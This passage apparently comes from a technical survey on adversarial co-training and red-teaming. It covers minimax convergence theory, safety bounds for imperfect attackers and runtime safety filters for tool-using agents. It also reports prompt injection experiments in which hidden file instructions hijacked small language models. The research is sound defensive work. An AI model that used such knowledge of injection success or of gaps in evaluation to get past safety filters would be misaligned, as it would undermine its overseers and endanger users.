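Cycles can also occur in zero-sum games. Suppose the defender chooses $x$ to lower $xy$ while the attacker chooses $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$, but if both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ simultaneously, $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$, so they spiral outward. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without drifting away.

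The average of the players' positions can still converge. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and Das Gupta, 2025) proves that with alternating steps, the average's error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps if both players mix all their options at equilibrium, as in the toy game with two guards and two attacks. Simultaneous steps appear limited to $1/\sqrt T$, so cutting the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many steps rather than ten times as many. One attacker update per defender update is enough here, but the developer has to deploy the average strategy. For neural networks, that means keeping many past defenders and choosing among them at random, rather than averaging their weights.

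Other games need a faster attacker. An example from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, is

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2.$$

If the attacker stays at $y=0$, the defender can lower $f$ by moving away from $x=0$. If the attacker instead adapts with its best response, $y=2.5x$, then $f$ becomes $5.25x^2$, so the defender should stay at $x=0$. Jin and colleagues call such a point a local minimax point. A defender training against a slow attacker will still leave it, for much the same reason as in the second scalar failure.

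A stability calculation shows that small gradient steps settle at zero only if the attacker makes more than one update per defender update. If the first term is $-6x^2$ instead, the attacker needs more than six. Jin and colleagues prove that for any fixed ratio of attacker to defender updates, there is a game with a local minimax point where training at that ratio won't settle. As the ratio grows without limit, the points where training can settle become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

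*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that a finite ratio is enough for any particular game if the equilibrium is well-behaved. Each such equilibrium has its own threshold, and training that starts nearby converges to the equilibrium if the ratio is above that threshold. Points that aren't equilibria become unstable once the ratio is high enough. Calculating the threshold requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

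### Games that no ratio can fix

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the game $xy$:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right).$$

At $x=0$, the attacker has two equally good options, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The defender adapts to the one the attacker is using, and then the attacker switches to the other. Hsieh and colleagues show that training falls into a cycle with a radius of about 1.15, even with methods designed to stop cycling in the game $xy$.

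Updating the attacker more often makes the cycle less harmful but doesn't end it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and equal update rates, $x$ swings between about −1.15 and 1.15, and an optimal attacker could score 4.3 against the defender at either extreme. With 100 attacker updates per defender update, the swing narrows to about ±0.12 and the score falls to 0.22. Training never settles because the only point where both gradients are zero is unstable at every ratio of attacker to defender updates.

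In another of their examples, a good solution is stable, but an unstable cycle around it repels training that approaches from outside. Averaging over time doesn't help in these examples, because the average can stop at a point that isn't a solution. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that even finding an approximate local solution can be computationally hard in games where one player's choice can restrict the other's. An algorithm that uses only the score and its gradients may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For ordinary minimisation, the number of queries needed to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed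 error.

That result left open the case closest to co-training, where the attacker's weights don't restrict the defender's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the players choose independently. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Unless such a method exists, no update ratio or training schedule can efficiently solve every game of this kind.

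These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier. The linear-quadratic game also lacks convexity, yet the double-loop method solves it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes another favourable case, a driving game in which the attacker pays a KL penalty. In an idealised version, each round of alternating updates shrinks the players' distance from the Nash equilibrium by at least a fixed factor, so they converge to it. But a game can be hard even when each player's own problem is easy. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is enough for gradient descent to find the global minimum of a single function, but when two players train against each other, *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026), as that paper's title states.

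### Ratios in language-model training

In some co-training systems, the attacker gets a head start or extra updates. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker alone against a frozen defender, then alternates. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) runs two attacker training jobs per defender job, and the second uses fresh attacks from the updated attacker. The defender then trains only if at least four successful pairs are available, so the ratio can exceed two to one.

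The attacker may need more or fewer than two jobs to catch up with the latest defender. The double-loop theorem suggests checking whether the attacker is still improving before updating the defender again. This check is not conclusive for language models, because an attacker can stop improving when it no longer finds new attacks, even if it hasn't reached a best response.

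## Theory: what survives when the attacker is only approximately optimal

In the linear-quadratic game, training still ends close to the equilibrium if the attacker falls slightly short of a best response. A safety guarantee for the finished defender also requires an upper bound on that shortfall, which the attacker's results can't provide. The guarantees that still hold come from methods that don't depend on how good the trained attacker is. Control theory has several such methods, and a version of one now applies to language-model agents that use tools.

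### A weak attacker understates the worst case

An attacker's result is only a lower bound on the worst-case harm, so apart from sampling noise, a suboptimal attacker always makes the defender look safer than it is.

In the scalar system, the defender plays $u=-Kx$ and the attacker plays $w=-Lx$. The next table gives costs, calculated with the formula from Zhang and colleagues, for a defender that corrects too weakly ($K=-4.6$) and one that overshoots ($K=-6.6$), both starting from $x=1$.

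| Attacker | Cost for $K=-4.6$ | Cost for $K=-6.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L=-2.56$ | 9 | 54 |
| $L=0$ (no attack) | 37 | 48 |
| $L=1$ | 51 | 43 |
| $L=2$ | 103 | 36 |
| $L=2.4$ | 513 | 33 |
| Worst case | No limit | 54 |

Against $K=-4.6$, the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47. A developer whose attacker stopped training at $L=1$ would measure a cost of 51 and could not tell from it that the cost is unbounded. With no attack, the weakly correcting defender looks better than the overshooting one. Testing both against the attacker that is optimal against the overshooting defender gives the same wrong ranking by a wider margin, with a cost of 9 for the weakly correcting defender and 54 for the overshooting one, because this attacker's pushes help a defender that corrects too little.

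The understatement is milder when the defender is robustly stable. Let $P_K$ be such a defender's worst-case cost and $L_K$ the best attacker against it. Completing the square, as in the proof of the gain bound, gives

$$P_K-J(K,L)=(\gamma^2-C^2P_K)\,(L-L_K)^2\sum_t x_t^2.$$

The understatement therefore depends on the square of the attacker's error. Against $K=-6.6$, running no attack understates the worst case by 6, and an attacker halfway to the optimum understates it by 1.8.

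### Training with an attacker that stops early

The earlier double-loop algorithm trains the attacker to convergence before every defender update. Cui and colleagues prove that a truncated attacker loop is enough. The attacker restarts from $L=0$ after each defender update and gets a fixed number of updates. The players take Newton steps, which are larger than the earlier algorithm's gradient steps.

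With several state variables, $P_K$ is a matrix. Let $P_{K,j}$ be the cost matrix that the $j$-th attacker achieves against controller $K$, and let $P^*$ be the cost matrix at equilibrium. As $j$ grows, $P_{K,j}$ rises toward $P_K but never passes it. Let $h$ be a limit on how far the starting controller's worst-case cost may exceed the equilibrium cost.

- **Theorem 3.** For every $h$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a number $\bar j$ such that $\|P_{K,j}-P_K\|\le\varepsilon$ whenever $j\ge\bar j$. The same $\bar j$ works for every robustly stable $K$ within the limit $h$, so the attacker doesn't need more and more updates as training goes on.
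- **Theorem 4.** Suppose each defender update contains an error $\Delta K_i$. If the largest error is below some threshold $d(h)$, then
$$\|\hat P_i-P^*\|\le\kappa_1\big(\|\hat P_1-P^*\|,\,i\big)+\xi_1\big(\sup_i\|\Delta K_i\|\big).$$
- **Theorem 5.** The attacker's updates obey the same kind of bound. For a fixed robustly stable controller with worst-case cost $\hat P_i$, if the errors $\Delta L_{i,j}$ stay below a threshold that depends on the controller, then
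$$\|\hat P_{i,j}-\hat P_i\|\le\kappa_2\big(\|\hat P_{i,1}-\hat P_i\|,\,j\big)+\xi_2\big(\sup_j\|\Delta L_{i,j}\|\big).$$
- **Corollary 1.** For any $\varepsilon>0$, finite numbers of defender updates and of attacker updates per defender update are enough to bring the computed cost matrix within $\varepsilon$ of $P^*$.

The $\kappa$ terms shrink to zero as the updates continue, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The $\xi$ terms are zero when there are no errors and grow with the largest one. Control theorists call this property small-disturbance input-to-state stability. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved it earlier for a controller without an opponent, and their proof shows why the errors don't pile up. Close to the optimum, each update multiplies the remaining distance $e_i$ by at most some $\sigma<1$ and adds at most $c\delta$, where $\delta$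 is the largest error. Therefore

$$e_{i+1}\le\sigma e_i+c\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_i\le\sigma^i e_0+\frac{c\delta}{1-\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma=\tfrac12$, the errors together never contribute more than $2c\delta$, however long training runs.

In the scalar system, training against a crude attacker still produces a nearly optimal controller. Suppose training starts from $K=-6.6$ and the attacker loop stops after one evaluation, so the defender prepares for one optimal push followed by no attack. Training then settles at $K=-5.469$ instead of the equilibrium value of $-5.496$, and the controller's true worst-case cost is only 0.03% above the optimum. With two evaluations, $K$ matches the equilibrium to three decimal places.

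The theorems require linear dynamics, quadratic costs, an allowed gain above the threshold $\gamma^*$ and a robustly stable first controller. The errors must also be small, but the theorems prove only that suitable error bounds exist, without giving their values. A successful run doesn't show that these conditions held. Starting from $K=-4.6$, which is not robustly stable, the loop with one evaluation happens to jump into the robust range and converges. With two evaluations, the improved attacker destabilises the system and training stops.

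None of the language-model systems discussed so far has a comparable theorem. In the linear game, more updates reliably bring the attacker closer to its best response, but they don't reliably do so for language-model attackers.

### The safety theorem with imperfect players

Liu and colleagues prove that Self-RedTeam's defender is safe on every prompt at an exact Nash equilibrium. We can extend the proof to players that only approximate an equilibrium. As before, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores at least 0. Let $\hat v$ be the average score when the trained attacker $\hat\pi_A$ plays the trained defender $\hat\pi_D$. Suppose that replacing only the attacker could lower this score by at most $\varepsilon_A$, and replacing only the defender could raise it by at most $\varepsilon_D$.

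1. A defender that refuses everything would score at least 0 against $\hat\pi_A$. The trained defender is within $\varepsilon_D$ of that, so $\hat v\ge-\varepsilon_D$.
2. An attacker that always sends some prompt $y$ can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon_A$. The defender's average score on $y$ is therefore at least $\hat v-\varepsilon_A$.
3. Together, these give an average score of at least $-(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D)$ on every prompt.

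To turn this into a probability, let $q$ be the chance of an unsafe response to $y$ and $s$ the highest score a safe response can earn. The average score on $y$ is then at most $(1-q)s-q$, so

$$q\;\le\;\frac{s+\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D}{1+s}.$$

If every safe response scores 0, the chance of an unsafe response is at most $\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D$. But if safe responses can score up to 1, the limit is 50% even when both players are perfect, as in the earlier counterexample. If each player falls short by 0.05, the limit rises to 55%.

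A developer can do better by measuring $\hat v$, which already reflects the defender's shortcomings. Step 2 then gives

$$q\;\le\;\frac{s-\hat v+\varepsilon_A}{1+s},$$

and $\varepsilon_D$ drops out. Suppose the right response to every prompt scores 1, as recommended earlier, and the measured average is 0.98.

| Attacker's shortfall $\varepsilon_A$ | Limit on the chance of an unsafe response |
|---|---|
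| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 1.98 | 100% |

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon_A$ is known to be small. Since $\varepsilon_A$ is $\hat v$ minus the defender's average score on its worst prompt, calculating it requires finding that prompt, which is what the attacker was trying to do. Suppose one defender is perfect on every prompt, and another is perfect except on one prompt that it always fails and the attacker never sends. The attacker gets identical results against both, but $\varepsilon_A$ is 0 against the first and 2 against the second.

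Training a stronger attacker can show that the old one was weak. If the new attacker brings the average down from 0.98 to 0.90, the old one's shortfall was at least 0.08. No number of such comparisons can show that a shortfall is small. An attacker trained with a KL penalty can fall far short even if its training is flawless. At $\beta=0.1$, the best penalised attacker exploits a one-in-a-million failure in only 2% of its attempts, which leaves it 98 percentage points short of an attacker that sends a failing prompt every time.

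### When one strong attack is not enough

A good attacker can also mislead the defender's training. Researchers who train image classifiers against attacks usually find a damaging change to each image, then adjust the classifier to resist that change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this method with Danskin's theorem. Let $h(\theta,x)$ be the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$ under attack $x$, and $g(\theta)=\max_x h(\theta,x)$ the worst-case loss. If $h$ is smooth and only one attack $x^*$ achieves the maximum, then

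$$\nabla g(\theta)=\nabla_\theta h(\theta,x^*),$$

so a small step that reduces the loss under $x^*$ also reduces the worst-case loss. The paper concedes that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for its networks, partly because its attacks only approximately maximise the loss, and relies on experiments showing that the method works anyway.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that adversarial training can fail even with an optimal attack. In their counterexample, which contradicts a corollary in the 2017 paper, the worst-case loss rises at any learning rate.

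This can happen, for example, when two attacks are equally harmful and the gradients of their losses are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-\tfrac12,1)$. Training on the first attack changes the weights by $-\eta g_1$, which lowers the first loss by $\eta$ but raises the second by $\eta/2$. The worst-case loss therefore rises by $\eta/2$. A step along $-(g_1+g_2)$ lowers both losses.

Such ties are likely in co-training. As the defender reduces its worst weakness, the next-worst becomes equally serious, and in the toy game with two guards, both attacks succeed equally often at equilibrium. To handle ties, Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients from several attacks so that the step reduces all of their losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts this method to text classifiers. But Latorre and colleagues found that the standard method still performed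 better for one common kind of image network, and they say current theory can't explain why.

A suboptimal attack can also halt training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the general form of Danskin's theorem requires at least one optimal attack, and that using the wrong attack can produce a gradient of zero. In red-teaming, an attacker whose prompts all get perfect responses gives the defender nothing to learn from, even if other prompts would succeed.

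The attacker may also be maximising the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers of image classifiers maximise a smooth substitute for the error rate. Better optimisation can't remove the gap between the substitute and the error rate. Red-teaming has the same problem when the judge's score differs from actual harm.

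### Imperfect defenders and growing lists of attacks

An imperfect defender does much less damage to the theory. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, study a defender that faces a finite list of $m$ losses, such as $m$ ways of corrupting an image. In each round, the attacker puts more weight on the losses that were high for earlier models. The defender's training then returns a model whose weighted average loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. After $T$ rounds, the developer draws one of the $T$ models at random for each use, and the expected loss satisfies

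$$\max_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}},$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve. A defender that trains 10% worse than the optimum thus ends up about 10% worse in the worst case. Finding a single model that is as good as the mixture can be computationally hard, but if the loss is convex in the models' predictions, the developer can average those predictions.

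The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $m$. For a list of $10^{500}$ prompts, about 920,000 rounds would bring the last term down to 0.05. In every round, however, the attacker must know the previous models' losses on the whole list, and this is the main obstacle. If the attacker's choices fall short of optimal by an average of $\varepsilon$, the bound rises by $\varepsilon$, so it depends on the same unknown quantity as the safety theorem.

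Double oracle is a related algorithm that starts with a short list of strategies for each player. It solves the game restricted to these lists, finds each player's best response to the other's strategy in that solution, adds these responses to the lists and repeats. In a finite game with exact best responses, it stops at an equilibrium of the full game.

In the toy game, suppose the lists start with the request guard and the disguised request, so the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker's best response is the planted instruction, which succeeds 50% of the time. The defender responds with the planting guard, and the algorithm then finds the equilibrium at 30%. But if the attacker can't write planted instructions, neither player finds an improvement in the first round. The algorithm stops with the request guard and a measured exploitability of zero, although the true exploitability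 is 20 percentage points.

Measured exploitability is a lower bound on true exploitability when the attacker is only approximately optimal and the value of the game is known. Liu and colleagues mention work from 2025 that uses a population of attackers to train against prompt injections. A population can contain attacks that a single attacker no longer produces, but it gives no upper bound on what attackers outside it could do.

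### A matrix test in place of an attacker

For linear systems, the bounded real lemma decides whether a controller is robustly stable without searching for attacks. As Zhang and colleagues state it, a controller $K$ is robustly stable exactly when some positive definite matrix $P$ makes

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}Q+K^\top RK+F^\top PF-P & F^\top PC\\ C^\top PF & C^\top PC-\gamma^2I\end{bmatrix},\qquad F=A-BK,$$

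negative definite. Multiplying $M$ on both sides by the vector of state and disturbance shows what this means:

$$x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru-\gamma^2w^\top w+x'^\top Px'-x^\top Px\;<\;0$$

whenever $x$ and $w$ are not both zero. Adding this up over all steps gives the gain bound again, for every disturbance at once.

The test separates the two defenders that the weak attackers ranked incorrectly. For $K=-6.6$, any $P$ between about 54.1 and 75.9 passes. For example, $P=66$ certifies that total harm is at most $66x_0^2+2.07\sum_t w_t^2$. For $K=-4.6$, no $P$ passes. Because the lemma holds in both directions, this failure proves that the controller is not robustly stable, whereas a failed certificate search for a neural network usually can't prove that.

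*A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee with less information. It models the opponent's unknown strategy as a matrix plus a bounded deviation. The matrices consistent with the observations form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The paper designs a controller that meets a stability condition at every corner. Because this condition is linear in the matrix, it also holds throughout the polytope. As more data shrink the polytope, the controller can be less cautious.

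Bianchin and colleagues assume an opponent is possible until the data rule it out, whereas in ordinary red-teaming, a developer who trusts a failed attack search assumes that attacks nobody found don't exist. Their approach requires known dynamics for the controller's side and a known limit on the opponent's deviations. Neither their approach nor the bounded real lemma has a counterpart that covers every conversation with a language model.

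### An untrusted policy with a runtime check

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) combines co-training with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the co-training succeeding. In a simulator, a controller learns to keep a robot safe while a second agent learns to cause failures by choosing disturbances from a bounded set. The method treats the resulting controller as untrusted and uses it only as a fallback. The robot can use any policy for ordinary driving or navigation.

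Before the robot carries out an action that the ordinary policy proposes, the filter runs a check, which Hsu and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. It simulates taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback controller.
2. It calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance, called the forward-reachable set.
3. It checks whether the robot could hit an obstacle or otherwise fail anywhere in that set.

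If the check succeeds, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback plan that passed the previous check. If co-training produces a poor fallback, the filter rejects more actions and the robot performs worse, but the filter still doesn't accept unsafe actions, provided that the real disturbances stay within the allowed set.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated race car with five state variables, about the largest system for which they could compute the exact solution. The filtered car had no safety violations under the worst-case disturbance from that solution. Without the filter, the learned controller mostly performed well but had some violations.

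Later work improves the training. *MAGICS* (2024) proves local convergence to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to build barrier functions, which mark the boundary a safety filter must not let the system cross. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to guardrails for generative AI and cites ISAACS.

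Applying the race-car check to a conversation would require a set containing every state the conversation could reach, whatever the user writes next. With no limit on the user's text, that set would probably be too large to certify anything. The check becomes practical if it covers only the few facts about the outside world that determine whether an agent has caused harm.

### A certificate for tool-using agents

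*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter of this kind. It summarises an agent's whole transcript as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a person has confirmed the change. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the tool calls the agent may make. The agent may always stop and hand control to a human.

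The certificate bounds the chance that the agent reaches an unsafe state, meaning that it has done irreversible harm, within a fixed number of steps. Baheri and Wei estimate from logs how often each tool call leads to each outcome, and surround every estimate with a set $C_{s,a}$ of probabilities that the data haven't ruled out. If the agent makes too few logged calls of some type, the set includes every probability distribution over the possible outcomes. They then work backward from the end of the task:

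$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\;\max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $D(s)$ is the list of permitted calls in state $s$, and $\bar V_0$ is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for others. The maximum over $a$ lets an attacker choose each call from this list, as if it had taken over the language model completely. The maximum over $q$ assumes the least favourable environment consistent with the logs. Both maxima are exact because the lists are short, so the bound has no unknown $\varepsilon_A$.

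The result holds for every controller behind the filter at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, so a developer can replace the language model without recalculating the result. On a small grid where the exact answer is known, the certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%.

In a file-system sandbox, Baheri and Wei compared the robust filter with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The hazards never appeared in the logs, so the simpler filter certified zero risk, and an adversary then caused harm every time. The robust filter blocked the hazards while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and tool call.

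They also hid malicious instructions in some of the files and tested seven controllers, six of them based on small Qwen2.5 language models. Harm occurred in 0% to 84.7% of episodes without the filter, depending on the controller, and in none of 1,050 episodes with it. Without the filter, the attack succeeded against one 7-billion-parameter model in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped all of these attacks without changing the model's overall task success rate of 55.3%.

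The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts and the tool call contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the outcome probabilities can also vary by up to $\eta$ with earlier history, the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps, so $\eta=0.01$ over ten steps adds up to 5 percentage points. Baheri and Wei's statistical test detected a problem when they removed the fact about confirmation, but they stress that passing the test doesn't prove the assumption. The list of possible outcomes for each call must also be complete. The certificate covers only harm that the chosen facts record, so it would cover dangerous instructions written in a chat only if one of the facts recorded them.

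### What a run of failed attacks proves

A developer without such a filter can still draw a limited conclusion from failed attacks. Suppose the attacker and defender are both fixed and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a run of $n$ failures would be surprising, so with 95% confidence

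$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac3n.$$

Baheri and Wei also use this kind of bound. For a controller with no unsafe outcomes in 150 episodes, the upper limit on the unsafe-outcome rate is 2%. Pooling all 1,050 episodes lowers the limit to 0.29%, but only for the average of the seven controllers. If six of them never failed, the seventh could still fail about 2% of the time.

The upper bound on the attack success rate also depends on how many test episodes include an attack. For the 7-billion-parameter model, only 39 of the 150 episodes contained a malicious instruction. Those 39 episodes alone give a bound of about 7.4%, which applies only to the type of attack tested. The certificate from the filter's calculation also covers other attacks, as long as its assumptions hold.

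It also matters whether the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts based on ten seed prompts may provide little more evidence about other seeds than ten attempts would. If the developer retrains the defender after seeing some results, the count has to restart with fresh attempts.

The distance-based bound from the discussion of KL penalties can extend the result to other attackers, with the tested attacker's distribution as the reference. After 1,000 failed attempts in a row, the tested attacker's success rate $p$ is at most about 0.3%, but the limit for attackers up to 2.3 nats away is just over 50%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take more than 700 billion failed attempts in a row.

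## Experiments outside language: defenders fitted to a weak attacker

A defender can beat the attacker it trained against and still lose to another attacker that obeys the same rules. Researchers have found this in simulated robots, image classifiers and Go programs. It can happen because the original attacker trained too little, because it produced too narrow a range of attacks, or because the defender degraded the signal that attacker learns from. The remedies differ, since more training doesn't help an attacker that can't produce the right attack. Most of these experiments don't separate the causes, but a few change only one factor at a time.

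### One attacker or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an attacker added its own commands to theirs, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. They then swapped attackers between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Robots trained with one attacker scored well against it but very badly against the attacker from any other run. The swapped-in attackers had the same strength limit, so the original attacker must have been far from a best response, which could not be seen from the reward at the end of training.

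Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. If the attacker always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind then topples it. A good attacker would choose a side at random, like the coin-flipping disturbance in the $(u-w)^2$ game. But the usual attacker network outputs a single push plus random noise, so it can't switch between two strong, opposite pushes.

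Their remedy is to train several attackers from different random starting weights and draw one for each practice run. Robots trained with three attackers also did well after swaps. The next table gives average rewards in held-out tests with no attacker, where the friction of the robots' body parts was changed.

| Robot | No attacker | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
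| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The benefit is large for the Hopper and negligible for the Ant. In separate tests that varied mass and friction, the Hopper trained with one attacker earned a slightly lower reward than the one trained with none (1,094 against 1,182), while the one trained with three attackers earned 2,039.

These results suggest that narrow attacks are the cause, but don't settle it. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of simulation fixed, so each of three attackers got only about a third of the practice, and longer training per attacker can't explain the improvement. But having more attackers raises the chance that one of them is strong, and the researchers say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. They suggest giving a single attacker a source of randomness to see whether the population's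 advantage disappears.

The swap test is also fairly easy to pass. Its scores are averaged over three attackers, which could hide one that wins. The swapped-in attackers had also trained against other robots, not the ones they faced in the test.

### Attackers that are too strong

Strengthening the attacker can leave the controller less robust than if it had trained alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker learns to topple an unstable system, such as two pendulums balanced end to end, much faster than a controller learns to balance it. The controller then practises mostly on situations it cannot recover from.

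They restrain both players with a condition from H-infinity control. A neural network $F$ assigns a number to each state $s$, and training penalises both players for violating

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\lambda^2\|w\|-\|r\|\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $w$ the disturbance, $r$ the reward and $\lambda$ the allowed gain. This resembles the inequality that would certify a language model, with the size of the reward in place of harm.

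Zhai and colleagues tested the controllers on robots with 100 combinations of altered masses. On the double pendulum, their method succeeded in 44.1% of tests, compared with 40.6% for the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues and 36.3% for training without an attacker. For a hopping robot, the rates were 38.4%, 20.4% and 14.6%, respectively. Another method, in which the attacker perturbs the controller's own commands, did worse than training without an attacker on three of the four tasks.

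The trained $F$ is not a certificate. The theorem behind the inequality requires $F$ to be non-negative, but Zhai and colleagues train it to predict how much better an action is than average, which is negative for below-average actions. In a running task, a large reward also means success, so bounding the reward's size does not bound harm.

*Taming the Adversary* builds the gain into the objective itself. Its method, CoDRA, trains the controller to lower, and the attacker to raise, the ratio

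$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\delta^t c_t}{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\delta^t\|w_t\|^2},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\delta$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The attacker gains from a harder push only if the cost rises by a larger proportion than the push's energy. The controller's update ignores the denominator, so the controller simply minimises cost and the ratio restrains only the attacker.

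The H-infinity gain is a maximum over all disturbances, while training measures the ratio for one learned attacker. The gain is also defined for a system that starts at rest, so the cost falls to zero as the push does. CoDRA's pendulums start slightly off balance and incur some cost even without a push, so in principle the attacker can make the ratio arbitrarily large with a small enough push. The gain bound for the linear game avoids this problem with a separate term for the starting state. *Taming the Adversary* leaves formal guarantees to future work.

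The paper compares CoDRA with six other methods over 20 random seeds. After training, it removes the attacker and applies a constant sideways force. The results for the double pendulum, where the attacker's limit in training was a force of 5, are:

| Constant force | CoDRA's cost | Lowest cost among the others | Method with that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | Random pushes |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | Random pushes |
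| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | Pinto and colleagues' method |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | Pinto and colleagues' method |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in at least 54% with the main comparison methods. At low forces, random pushes worked better on this task than Pinto and colleagues' unrestrained learned attacker.

CoDRA had no clear advantage on the easier single pendulum. Under a force of 6, its average cost was 34.1, against 28.5 for Pinto and colleagues' method, a difference well within the variation between seeds. It did badly on a double pendulum with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, at 6.17 against 1.65 for the best method. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished controllers, and the paper acknowledges that its force test doesn't measure the worst case.

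Other recent methods also limit the attacker. *LiRA* (2024) pulls it toward a fixed distribution of disturbances, much as a KL penalty does, and adjusts the strength of the pull automatically. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the attacker separately in each situation, so that a chosen fraction of the gap between normal and worst-case reward stays within the defender's reach. The problem remains open, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still cites unstable training as a reason for new methods. The drawback of all such limits is that the defender never practises against the attacks they exclude.

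### Weak attacks and narrow attacks on image classifiers

Image classifiers provide a cleaner test of narrowness. The attack that requires the least computation takes one step. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's loss, then changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in that direction. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time.

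In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers of small photographs on one-step attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They then tested the classifiers with a 50-step attack, restarted ten times from random points.

| Start of the one-step attack | Step size | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
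| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point within the limit | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point within the limit | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point within the limit | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

All four versions calculate the attack's direction only once, so they use the same amount of computation per attack. They differ in the variety of changes the classifier is trained on. An attack that starts from the original image changes each pixel by the full 8/255 or not at all. A step of 16/255 also ends at the 8/255 limit, wherever it starts. The two successful versions include changes between zero and 8/255. When Wong and colleagues attacked a classifier that had failed, the attacks that fooled it tended to use these intermediate changes.

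The attacker's narrowness therefore mattered far more than its weakness. Training on a seven-step attack gave 50.7% accuracy under the 50-step attack, only a few percentage points higher than the best one-step version, and took more than five times as long.

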